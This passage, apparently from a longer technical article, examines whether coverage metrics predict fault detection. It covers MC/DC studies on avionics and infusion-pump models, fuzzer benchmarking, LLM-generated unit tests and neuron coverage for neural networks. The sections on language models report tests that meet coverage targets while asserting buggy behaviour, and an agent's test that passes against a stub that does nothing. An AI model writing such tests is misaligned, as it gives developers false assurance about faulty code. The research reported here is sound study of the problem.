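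The researchers first suspected a mistake in their own software, but the suites had the intended coverage. The aircraft's design explained the result. It carries two flight guidance units, an active one and a spare that copies its state from the active unit. Most of the generated tests made the unit under test the spare, then put it into the required state through the link between the two. The unit entered every required state, but the tests barely used the complicated rules that an active unit follows to choose its modes, where the faults had been planted.

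The tool searched for the shortest sequence of inputs that satisfied each item, and that sequence usually relied on the link to the other unit, although nobody had designed the tool to evade the rules. The average test was barely more than one step long. When the researchers forced the unit to stay active, the weakest suite improved from 32 faults to 46 and another from 58 to 59, but both still revealed fewer than the random tests. This fix also required someone to know that the link existed, and the researchers expect similar problems in other critical systems with synchronised spares.

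### Generated suites and random suites of equal size

In 2015, Gay and colleagues, again including Heimdahl and Whalen, ran a larger comparison on seven systems: two parts of a cockpit display manager, the vertical and lateral mode logic of a flight guidance system, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 mutants of each.

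For each criterion, the team generated tests with a model checker and removed redundant ones at random until every remaining test added coverage. They repeated the removal to produce 50 suites, and matched each with a random suite with the same total number of input steps. The experiment compares how well two methods use the same number of steps. It does not measure a correlation, so fixing the size does not raise the problem that Chen and colleagues found in the Java studies.

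They judged every suite with two oracles. The output-only oracle checks just the system's outputs, which is the usual practice. The maximum oracle also checks every internal variable, but it often takes too much work because someone has to specify the correct value of each variable.

The table shows the median share of mutants that suites generated for MC/DC detected with the output-only oracle.

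| System | Suites generated for MC/DC | Random suites of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display manager, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display manager, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

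Random inputs did better than inputs chosen to satisfy the criterion that aviation rules demand on all four aircraft systems. Suites generated for decision coverage, a weaker criterion, fell short of random suites by a wider margin. For lateral flight guidance, they detected 34.2% of the mutants, while random suites detected 57.6%. This is the "up to 40.6% fewer faults" in the paper's introduction, but the largest shortfall in the results is 59.2%, for the first part of the display manager.

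Masking explains much of this. With the maximum oracle, the MC/DC suites for that part of the display manager detected 88.6% of the mutants instead of 18.6%. The tests disturbed some internal variable in most of the faulty versions, but the error seldom reached an output. The model checker's tests are especially prone to masking because they are short and leave most inputs at their default values. The Software Engineering Center's slides *Assessing Testing Evidence* (2015) show a typical example with two steps and five inputs, in which nine of the ten values are "false" or zero. The random test beside it has four steps and changes nearly every value. An error is more likely to reach an output when the test is longer and its inputs are more varied.

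The other three systems show the opposite pattern. Large parts of them become active only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random testing is unlikely to produce. On the docking system, 1,000 random tests covered less than half of the MC/DC items, while the generated suites covered 92%. Coverage was a useful target there because the tool, in trying to increase it, reached code that random inputs never did. Even so, with the output-only oracle, the MC/DC suites missed more than half of the mutants in each of these systems.

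### Real faults in an infusion pump

The two infusion pump components also came in early versions with real faults, seven in the prescription component and three in the alarm component. One fault allowed the pump to start with an empty drug reservoir. Another allowed a patient who had just received an extra dose to get a second one immediately if the pump stopped and restarted.

On the prescription component, suites generated for MC/DC did far worse with the output-only oracle, with 1.8% of their tests failing, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. The paper's figure of 93.4% worse performance on real faults comes from this difference. The figure compares the share of tests that failed, not the number of faults found, because all seven faults were in one program and the researchers could not tell which one caused a given failure. Even if only 1.8% of a suite's tests fail, the tester knows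 that something is wrong, so the figure probably overstates the practical loss.

With the maximum oracle, the order reversed, and 46.0% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 34.4% of the random tests. The MC/DC tests had triggered the faults but ended, usually after one or two steps, before the effects reached an output.

Many of the real faults were omissions or ambiguities in the specification, and neither coverage criteria nor mutants include faults of this kind. This may be why coverage helped find the mutants in the infusion pump but helped much less in finding its real faults.

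These results depend on the test generator as well as the criterion. A tool that preferred longer tests might do better, and so might the complete suites before the researchers removed redundant tests. The evidence also comes mainly from one research group, whose studies reuse several of the same aircraft systems. Still, the MC/DC suites covered 100% of the items for three of the four aircraft systems and 95% for the fourth, so an inspector could not have detected a problem from those figures alone.

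### Coverage as a supplement to random tests

Gay and colleagues also used coverage to select existing tests rather than generate new ones. They went through the 1,000 random tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new. On the aircraft systems, the resulting suites usually detected slightly more mutants than random suites of equal size. The largest gain was 13.1%, for vertical flight guidance. On the other three systems there was little or no gain, because the random tests missed much of the code.

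The paper's abstract gives a different figure, up to 13.5% more faults, and a different baseline, the suites generated specifically for coverage. The 13.5% looks like a misplaced decimal point. *Moving the Goalposts*, a short 2014 summary by Gay, Staats and colleagues, gives 135% for the same kind of comparison, and the 2015 results contain gaps of that size. For decision coverage on lateral flight guidance, the random tests selected for coverage detected 80.7% of the mutants and the generated suites detected 34.2%, so the random tests detected 136% more.

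Most of that difference has little to do with using coverage to select tests. The medians allow a rough breakdown:

| Suite | Mutants detected | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for decision coverage | 34.2% | |
| Random, same size as the generated suite | 57.6% | 23.4 points |
| Random, same size as the selected suite | 77.8% | 20.2 points |
| Random tests selected for decision coverage | 80.7% | 2.9 points |

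The first gain comes from using random inputs instead of minimal ones, and the second from using a larger suite. Only the last 2.9 points come from selecting by coverage. The last suite detects more than twice as many mutants as the first, but the coverage score alone does not distinguish them because both satisfy the same criterion.

### Observable MC/DC

If masking is the main problem, one remedy is a criterion that doesn't count masked tests. Whalen, Gay and colleagues proposed one in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2013). Ordinary MC/DC requires a condition to affect its own decision, while Observable MC/DC requires it to affect something the oracle checks, usually an output.

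Let P(t) be the output of program P on test t, and let P[c := true](t) be the output when condition c is forced to be true at one point in the run. For every condition c, the suite must contain a test t and a test u such that

P(t) ≠ P[c := true](t) and P(u) ≠ P[c := false](u).

In the two-line program, the suite TTF, FTF, TFT has only one test with B false, TFT. Forcing B to be true in that test changes x, but the output stays true because C is true. The suite therefore fails Observable MC/DC until the tester adds a test such as TFF, where forcing B to be true changes the output. The criterion follows the effect of B through both lines, so they don't need to be combined into one.

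Running the program again for every forced value would be slow, so Whalen and colleagues attach a label to each condition and track whether the label reaches an output. This approximation sometimes counts a condition as affecting the output when it doesn't. For example, if a program sets its output to 0 whether c is true or false, c has no effect, but its label still reaches the output.

Test suites generated for Observable MC/DC detected between 2% and 88% more faults than suites generated for MC/DC on four aircraft subsystems and a microwave oven controller when the oracle checked only outputs. The advantage shrank to between 1% and 14% when the oracle checked all internal variables, as one would expect if the main benefit of Observable MC/DC is that it makes errors reach an output.

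Gay and colleagues found a similar improvement in 2015. For the first part of the display manager, MC/DC suites detected 18.6% of mutants and Observable MC/DC suites detected 90.5%. Part of that increase came from the larger size of the Observable MC/DC suites, since random suites of the same two sizes detected 36.0% and 83.5% respectively. On the aircraft systems, Observable MC/DC suites detected between 5.8% and 26.0% more mutants than random suites of equal size, whereas ordinary MC/DC suites had detected fewer than random suites in every case.

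The results on the real faults were mixed. In the prescription component, 40.4% of the Observable MC/DC tests failed with the output-only oracle, compared with 30.3% of random tests. In the alarm component, only 40.4% failed, compared with 94.4% of random tests. One of the alarm faults made the pump ignore any alarm condition in its first step. Random inputs triggered that fault almost every time, so it probably caused most of the random test failures.

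Observable MC/DC is also harder to satisfy, and the model checker reached only 51% of it on the docking system. Even with 100% coverage, the last of the four steps still requires an oracle that recognises a wrong output. In all these experiments, a correct version of the program supplied the expected results. A team testing a new system has to work them out separately, and tests made of arbitrary input values can be hard for a person to judge.

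### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Security testers also use programs that generate inputs to increase coverage, with much better results. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, such as small PDF files for a PDF reader. It alters one at random, perhaps by changing some bytes or joining two files, and runs the program on the result. If the program executes code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the altered input to the collection and later alters it again. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to investigate. Researchers have since adapted this method to neural networks.

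Keeping the inputs that reach new code greatly reduces the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes. A random file passes with a probability of 1 in 256⁴, or about one in 4.3 billion. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, an input with the correct first byte reaches a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps it. If the fuzzer then tries random values for the next byte only, it needs 256 attempts per byte on average, or about 1,000 in all. Real fuzzers also spend attempts changing the wrong bytes, but they still need far fewer than four billion. The same kind of obstacle made random testing nearly useless on the docking system.

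### Does the fuzzer with the most coverage find the most bugs?

Fuzzer developers also often use coverage to decide which fuzzer is best, because the fuzzers they compare might find no bugs in well-maintained programs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested whether coverage is a safe substitute for bug counts. They ran each of ten fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 C programs, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. The fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the programs.

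In the other 17 programs, coverage and the number of bugs found had a very strong average correlation of 0.91. This figure describes how the two totals grow during a run, and it is high partly because neither total can fall.

On average, the correlation between ranking the fuzzers by coverage and ranking them by bug count was only about 0.50. The researchers also compared pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both coverage and bugs. Across their different measures, coverage and bugs usually gave opposite results on 10% to 20% of programs. For branch coverage and number of bugs, the figure was 11% at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

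A developer whose fuzzers have found no bugs can only check whether the difference in coverage is significant. When Böhme and colleagues compared pairs of fuzzers and required only a significant difference in coverage, the fuzzer with higher branch coverage found fewer bugs on 18% to 23% of programs. They do not report how often the fuzzer with the highest coverage among all ten would not be the best at finding bugs, but the weak agreement between the rankings suggests that this would not be unusual.

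*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study co-authored by Böhme, attributes much of the problem to the bug counts. It reused the data for nine of the fuzzers and the 16 test targets with enough bugs. The researchers repeatedly split the targets into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.84 for rankings by coverage but only 0.37 for rankings by bugs. A fuzzer that found the most bugs in one half often came fourth to sixth in the other.

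Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half at 0.63. A developer choosing a fuzzer to find the most bugs in new programs would therefore have done better to compare coverage than bugs already found. The advantage nearly disappeared on Magma, a collection of programs to which researchers have added 138 known bugs. There, coverage predicted the bug ranking at 0.61, and bugs predicted it at 0.60.

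This weakens the 2022 objection but doesn't remove it. Some of the disagreement between coverage and bug counts was random noise in the bug counts, which no measure could have predicted. But a stable ranking is not necessarily correct, and 0.63 still leaves plenty of room for error. Goodhart's law also applies to bug counts, since developers can tune a fuzzer to the known bugs in a benchmark. Böhme and colleagues recommend reporting both coverage and bug counts, and advise against scores that only one family of fuzzers produces, such as the fuzzer AFL's own count of "paths".

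### Why pursuing coverage works for fuzzers

The model checker and the fuzzer both look for inputs that raise coverage. After finding one, the model checker moves on to the next coverage item. The fuzzer uses the input as a starting point and may run thousands of variations on it. Over a day it can run a small program many millions of times. The same code therefore executes with many different values, and a later value may expose an error that an earlier one masked.

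Böhme and colleagues found that bugs kept turning up after coverage had nearly stopped rising, as in the earlier experiment on Eiffel classes. Within 15 minutes, a fuzzer had reached most of the branches it would reach in 23 hours, partly because the sample inputs covered much of the program from the start. After that, small increases in coverage went with large increases in the number of bugs found.

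Fuzzers also have a simple oracle, since a crash is wrong whatever the input was. Testers usually add a sanitizer, which inserts checks throughout the program and stops it as soon as a check detects an error such as memory misuse. The fuzzer can therefore detect such an error even if it never affects the output. For this class of fault, a sanitizer gives testers part of the benefit that Gay and colleagues got from the maximum oracle, without anyone having to specify the correct value of every variable.

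Users generally judge a fuzzer by the bugs it reports. The fuzzer uses coverage to guide its search, and an input that raises coverage without exposing a bug uses only a little computing time. Böhme and colleagues still consider coverage an excellent goal for a fuzzer, because bugs are too rare to guide the search. In certification, however, the coverage figure is part of the evidence that testing was adequate, so a test that raises it without checking anything can do harm.

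Checking only for crashes also limits what fuzzers can find. Given the earlier stopping-distance function, a fuzzer would probably soon try a deceleration of zero and crash the program with a division by zero. It could then run for a year without reporting the missing 30 metres, because the program does not crash when it returns 40 metres instead of 70.

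## Coverage of tests written by language models

Fuzzers mostly look for crashes, so nobody has to work out what the program should have returned. Large language models, which generate text and code from written requests, can also write assertions with specific expected values. But a model usually derives those values from the code it is testing. If the code is wrong, the expected values may be wrong too, and the coverage figure does not show this.

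### How tools accept a model's tests

A typical request to a language model contains the method to test, parts of the surrounding class and an instruction to write unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program. A test-generation tool then compiles and runs the tests. Some tools also tell the model which lines remain uncovered and request more tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) points out that developers whose new tests fail investigate whether the test or the code is wrong. Test-generation tools are designed on the assumption that the code is right, so they have the model repair the failing test or they discard it.

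Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, reviewed 16 earlier evaluations of tests written by language models, all of which showed the model the code under test. Most reported how many tests compiled or passed and how much code they covered. Only four measured whether the tests detected real faults, and only one considered that the code might already be faulty.

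Three lines are enough to show what can go wrong:

```python
def may_start(reservoir_ml):
    return reservoir_ml >= 0
assert may_start(0) == True
```

The function should stop an infusion pump from starting with an empty drug reservoir, but it checks for `>= 0` instead of `> 0`. A model that bases its test on the code writes `True` as the expected value for an empty reservoir, because `0 >= 0` is true. The test passes with 100% statement and branch coverage. If a programmer later corrects the function, the test fails, and the correction looks like a mistake.

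The mutation score is misleading here too. A common mutation replaces `>=` with `>`, which in this case produces the correct function. The test fails on that mutant, which raises the score even though the mutant is the correct program.

Zhao and colleagues give an example from the Java library Apache Commons Lang. Its method `StringUtils.equals` should treat two texts with the same characters as equal, even if the program stores them as different types. A faulty version returned false for such a pair. A language model given this version wrote a test that checked for false, but it wrote one that checked for true when given the corrected version.

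Older test generators, such as Randoop, also record a program's current output as the expected output. A language model can sometimes do better, because a method's name or comments may suggest what the method is for. But *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model tended to judge assertions by what the code did, even when the code was faulty.

### 318 real faults and 13 model settings

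Zhao and colleagues repeated earlier analyses, by Inozemtseva and Holmes and by Papadakis and colleagues, on tests written by 11 language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran two of the models with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. The models date from around 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

The faults came from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects that includes a faulty and a corrected version of each program. The researchers chose 318 methods that developers had changed to fix a fault. In each of the 13 settings, the model wrote one suite from the faulty version of each method and one from the corrected version. This gave 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. A suite detected the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the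 faulty one.

The researchers then calculated correlations across the pooled suites from all settings, within each setting, and between settings, using one data point per setting.

### When the code shown is correct

Teams often want tests that will fail if a later change breaks working code. To simulate such a change, the researchers took the tests written from the corrected code and ran them on the faulty version, as if a programmer had just introduced the fault.

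The table shows how well each measure correlated, across the 13 settings, with the share of faults detected. The last three columns use a fixed number of tests per method. An asterisk marks a correlation that is not statistically significant.

| Measure | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21* | 0.53* | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
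| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.10* | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.49* | 0.35* | 0.39* | 0.53* |

Branch coverage and the raw mutation score both predicted well which model wrote the better tests. Kendall's τ was 0.76 for both, so in about 88% of pairs of settings, the tests from the setting with the higher score also detected more faults.

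However, the correlation of 0.86 is based on only thirteen settings, some of which are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. Even if the settings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.96. The result also depends on the averaging method. These figures give every method under test equal weight. When the researchers instead pooled the branches of all the methods, which lets a few long methods dominate, the correlation for branch coverage fell to 0.54 and was no longer significant.

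Within a single setting, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was typically below 0.2, so a developer who always uses the same model learns little from coverage about which of its test suites are good. Groce and colleagues had found the same pattern in their SpiderMonkey experiment, where coverage mostly indicated which generator had produced a suite. A more capable model probably reaches more code and writes better assertions. The researchers did not ask any model to maximise coverage, so the correlation might not hold if developers tuned their models to raise coverage.

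The number of tests mattered much less than in the two earlier studies. Across the pooled suites, its correlation with the mutation scores was between −0.11 and 0.10. Fixing the number of tests usually weakened the other correlations only slightly, although the correlation for statement coverage mostly disappeared at three tests per method. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier studies to how the suites were made. Those studies sampled tests at random, so more tests automatically exercised more of the program. Here a model wrote each suite for one method, and the number of tests probably reflects how much testing that method needs.

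### When the code shown may be faulty

When the models instead saw the faulty version and had to expose the fault already in it, coverage correlated only weakly with fault detection in all three comparisons. The paper does not give these coefficients, but on its scale "weak" means below 0.4.

Mutation analysis does not apply here because it requires every test to pass on the original program, and a test that exposes the program's fault fails on it. A researcher would have to remove exactly the tests that found the fault before calculating the score.

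*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), by the same team and with the same methods and settings, reports how often models write tests that assert a fault. When the models saw faulty code, 3.8% of their tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one, compared with 0.5% when they saw corrected code. The share of tests that exposed the fault was 3.0% with faulty code and 8.5% with corrected code. Most of the remaining tests did not distinguish the two versions.

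Better models may not solve this. Settings that produced a larger share of fault-exposing tests when given correct code also tended to assert the fault more often when given faulty code (r = 0.72). A model that is better at inferring what code does may also reproduce the code's mistakes more accurately in its tests.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured separately how often test inputs triggered faults and how often assertions detected them. They collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models, leaving out faults that were easy to trigger. They picked suites from a pool of generated tests to reach the highest available statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. Depending on the criterion, 32% to 39% of the faults produced a wrong output during testing, but the suites detected only about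 1% to 2% of them. In nearly all the other cases where a fault produced a wrong output, the assertions still passed.

Charoosaei and colleagues made coverage an explicit target. They planted faults in 145 past code changes to three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and covered the changed lines. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests asserted the faulty behavior as correct. Only 2% to 5% exposed the fault, and an ordinary test-generation tool would have discarded those because they failed.

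The researchers then followed the tests that asserted faulty behavior as correct through later changes to the projects. Between 83% and 91% still did so at the end of the period studied. The experiment shows that a test can meet a coverage target while asserting a fault, but it does not show how much the target contributed, because there was no comparison group of tests written without one.

### Weak assertions in coding agents' tests

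Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run programs on their own. An agent can run its tests and fix them until they pass, but the tests may still check very little. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks and then replaced the code under test with a stub that does nothing, which should make good tests fail.

In one task, the code processed incoming email, and the stub only returned 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test using messages that the program had already seen. The test checked that the result was 0, that the program had made no calls to change anything, and that the mailbox still held two messages. All of this was also true with the stub, so the test passed even though the program no longer worked. Raghavendra and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly when they examined the best models' failures. GPT-5.4 had the highest success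 rate, at 44%. Success required the tests to cover a list of behaviours chosen by experts as well as detect the stub, so the agents' tests detected the stub more often than they succeeded overall.

Other measurements are more favourable to agents. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude, Cursor and Codex reached about 93% line coverage and mutation scores of 84% to 86% on one group of projects, compared with 81% and 67% for the human baseline. Codex wrote an average of 32 tests and Claude 152, yet their mutation scores differed by less than three points. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classified 14.6% of agents' assertions as weak, for example because they checked only that a value existed. The share in human-written tests was only slightly lower. These studies suggest that agents don't generally write weaker assertions than people, but a high mutation score does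 not show that the expected values are correct.

Tests written by language models can omit relevant inputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests generated by four models, including GPT-5.4. The assertions were strong on average, but the tests tried a null (missing) value in only 35% of the cases where one was relevant, and a negative number in only 24%. They also rarely checked the code that handles errors.

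Low coverage is still a useful warning about agents' work. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests that agents submitted to Java and Python projects. Existing tests executed only 27% of the changed lines in Python and 62% in Java. When agents changed tests as well as code, their tests raised coverage in only 23% of the Python pull requests and 36% of the Java ones.

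### Generating tests to detect chosen mutants

One remedy is to give the model a specific fault to detect instead of a line to cover. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a written concern, in this case about privacy. A model adds a fault of that kind that existing tests miss, then writes a test that fails on the altered code and passes on the original.

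Meta ran the tool on 10,795 classes, and it generated 571 tests. A filter that kept only tests that raised line coverage would have discarded 277 of them. Engineers who reviewed the tool's tests accepted 73% and judged 36% relevant to privacy.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of small programs, higher than those of the established test generator EvoSuite. The method guides the model with undetected mutants, so it optimises the same score that the researchers use to judge it. Goodhart's law applies to mutation scores as well as to line coverage, and the researchers did not measure detection of real faults.

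The prompt in Meta's tool also describes the original code as correct, and the tool requires every test to pass on that code. The tests can therefore catch mistakes introduced later, but they can't expose a fault that is already there.

### Writing tests without the code

To find existing faults, Zhao and colleagues first asked the model to write a docstring, a short description of what the method should do. They then gave it the docstring without the code and asked for tests. In a more demanding version, the model had to look for logical mistakes and missing checks before writing the docstring.

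The table gives the average results over the 13 settings for the 318 faulty methods.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods whose fault it exposed | Methods with a test that asserted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 | 62 |
| Faulty code and description | 52 | 61 |
| Neither | 55 | 29 |
| Description only | 73 | 48 |
| Description only, written after looking for mistakes | 87 | 42 |

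The models exposed more faults when they were given only the method's name, its inputs and the rest of the class than when they were also given the method's faulty code. Adding a description helped little as long as the faulty code remained, whereas the best version nearly doubled the number of faults exposed.

This approach can reveal missing code, which coverage cannot. For example, one method put text into a web page without first converting special characters. The more careful description included the conversion, and the resulting tests exposed the fault.

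The best version still missed almost three quarters of the faults, and the share of tests that failed on both versions of the code rose from about 16% to 18%. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that the description also comes from the faulty code. Two people checked the descriptions from two of the models and found that 15% of one model's and 21% of the other's repeated the original fault.

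In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had models write both programs and tests for short programming tasks. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Hamidi and colleagues had models use the task description to rewrite the tests' assertions, which raised fault detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

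More precise requirements may help further. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that writing one test for each rule in a specification caught more faults and rejected correct code less often. The benefit was limited to small functions where the original request left special cases unstated, and someone first had to decide how the program should handle them.

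## Neuron coverage and the attempt to maximise it

Line coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the network's code. A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks turns negative values into zero. The code describes only this arithmetic. Whether the network recognises a stop sign depends on the weights, which a training program adjusts until the network's answers fit a large set of examples, so a well-trained network and one with random weights can run the same lines.

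In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of Python code in each of 15 networks. They proposed counting activated neurons instead.

### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses. For a set of test inputs T and a network whose neurons form the set N,

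neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and the bars mean "the number of". (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires the output to exceed t for every input, but the text around it makes clear that one is enough.) Where layers work on different scales, Pei and colleagues rescale the outputs so that the least active neuron in a layer gets 0 and the most active gets 1. Whether a neuron counts as active then depends on its neighbours as well as on its own output.

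Take a network with five hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output, and one output neuron. The table gives made-up outputs for two inputs.

| | Hidden 1 | Hidden 2 | Hidden 3 | Hidden 4 | Hidden 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Second input | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With t = 0, the first input activates four of the six neurons, so coverage is 67%. With t = 0.75, it activates only one, and coverage is 17%. Adding the second input raises coverage to 83% with t = 0 and 50% with t = 0.75. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, also get scores of 67% and 17% in their own six-neuron example.

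The threshold matters even more in real networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage that sets of ordinary images achieved in eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of t = 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. A team could meet almost any coverage target by choosing a low enough threshold.

In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) activated every neuron of LeNet-1, a small network for reading handwritten digits, with only two inputs at an activation threshold of t = 0. They continued to find wrong behaviour after reaching full coverage. Pei and colleagues tested the same design at t = 0.75, and all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% of the neurons.

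### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore is a tool that looks for inputs on which similar networks disagree. Pei and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, photographs, frames from driving videos, PDF files and Android apps, with three networks for each kind of data. The networks for PDF files and apps had to detect malicious software.

For an image, the tool works as follows:

1. It takes an image that all three networks classify the same way, for example as a car.
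2. It picks one network at random, and also a neuron that no test has activated so far.
3. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the networks' confidence that the image shows a car, and how it would affect the output of the idle neuron.
4. It changes the image slightly, so as to lower the chosen network's confidence while keeping the other networks' confidence high and raising the neuron's output.
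5. It repeats the last two steps until the chosen network disagrees with the others. Then it saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves on to another starting image.

The search stops when coverage reaches a level that the tester has set. Each change to the image increases the quantity

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that image x belongs to class c, j is the chosen network, the sum runs over the other networks, and f_n(x) is the output of the idle neuron. A larger λ₂ gives more weight to coverage. The direction of the change is the gradient of this quantity with respect to the image. Training uses the same kind of calculation, except that it changes the weights and leaves the image alone.

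The researchers restricted the changes so that the images stayed plausible. The tool could brighten or darken a whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle as if something had blocked the lens, or add small black spots like dirt.

DeepXplore uses disagreement between the networks as its oracle, so nobody has to label the new images. In one example, a driving network correctly steered left on a bend but steered right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, averaging about one per second on a laptop. It cannot find a mistake when all three networks make it. Sekhon and Fleming ran into this problem when they used the tool, and also found that it flagged some correct answers as errors.

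### The case for neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, so a test set that activates more neurons exercises more of the rules the network has learned. Their first evidence is a comparison with line coverage. The ten inputs that ran every line never activated more than 34% of the neurons at t = 0.75. This is a good argument against line coverage, but lower scores alone don't make neuron coverage a better measure.

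With all 10,000 MNIST test images, neuron coverage was 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% for the three digit-recognition networks, so ordinary testing left many neurons inactive. The PDF test set reached 100% coverage, but DeepXplore still found 789 to 1,253 disagreements for each of the PDF networks, which shows that full neuron coverage did not mean testing was complete.

Another experiment compared the neurons that pairs of digit images activate. In a network with 268 neurons, a single image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. Neuron activity therefore reflects what is in an image, and a varied set of ordinary images will tend to cover more neurons than a set of similar ones. The experiment did not test whether covering more neurons exposes more mistakes.

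Pei and colleagues came closest to testing that when they compared DeepXplore with and without its coverage term. They ran the comparison three times on digits, with 2,000 starting images each time.

| Run | Neuron coverage without / with the term | Average distance from starting image without / with | Disagreements found without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 237.9 / 283.3 | 871 / 776 |
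| 2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 194.6 / 253.2 | 789 / 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 170.8 / 182.7 | 734 / 658 |

Adding the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because tiny variations on one bad image can produce any number of disagreements with the same cause. They prefer to measure diversity by distance, the summed difference between the pixels of the new image and the original.

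The point about causes is sound, since several failures can come from one fault, but the distance doesn't measure the number of causes either. In this experiment the tool could only brighten or darken the whole image, so a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness.

Pei and colleagues also compared DeepXplore's inputs with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. DeepXplore's inputs covered 33.2% more neurons on average than adversarial examples, and 34.4% more than ordinary test inputs. They take this as a sign that adversarial examples test too little of a network. The two figures also mean that inputs designed to make a network fail covered almost the same share of neurons as inputs it mostly handles correctly.

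### DeepTest and steering networks

*DeepTest* (Tian et al., 2017) applied neuron coverage to three networks that had done well in a public competition for self-driving software. Each network takes camera images and outputs a steering angle. DeepTest alters the images to mimic conditions a car might meet, such as different lighting, blur, fog, rain or a slightly rotated camera. It applies two randomly chosen changes at a time and keeps the new image if it activates a neuron that no earlier image activated. Each kept image becomes a starting point for further changes, much as in a coverage-guided fuzzer.

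The oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule that relates one output to another. Light rain does not change where the road goes, so the steering angle for the rainy image should stay close to the angle the human driver chose for the original. Tian and colleagues allowed some deviation because the networks made small errors even on the original images. They also excluded changes such as large rotations, which might change the correct angle.

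The guided search raised coverage well above the level reached by applying the changes one at a time. One of the networks combines three smaller ones, which the table lists separately.

| Network, t = 0.2 | 100 original images | 7,000 images, one change each | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, image part | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
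| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

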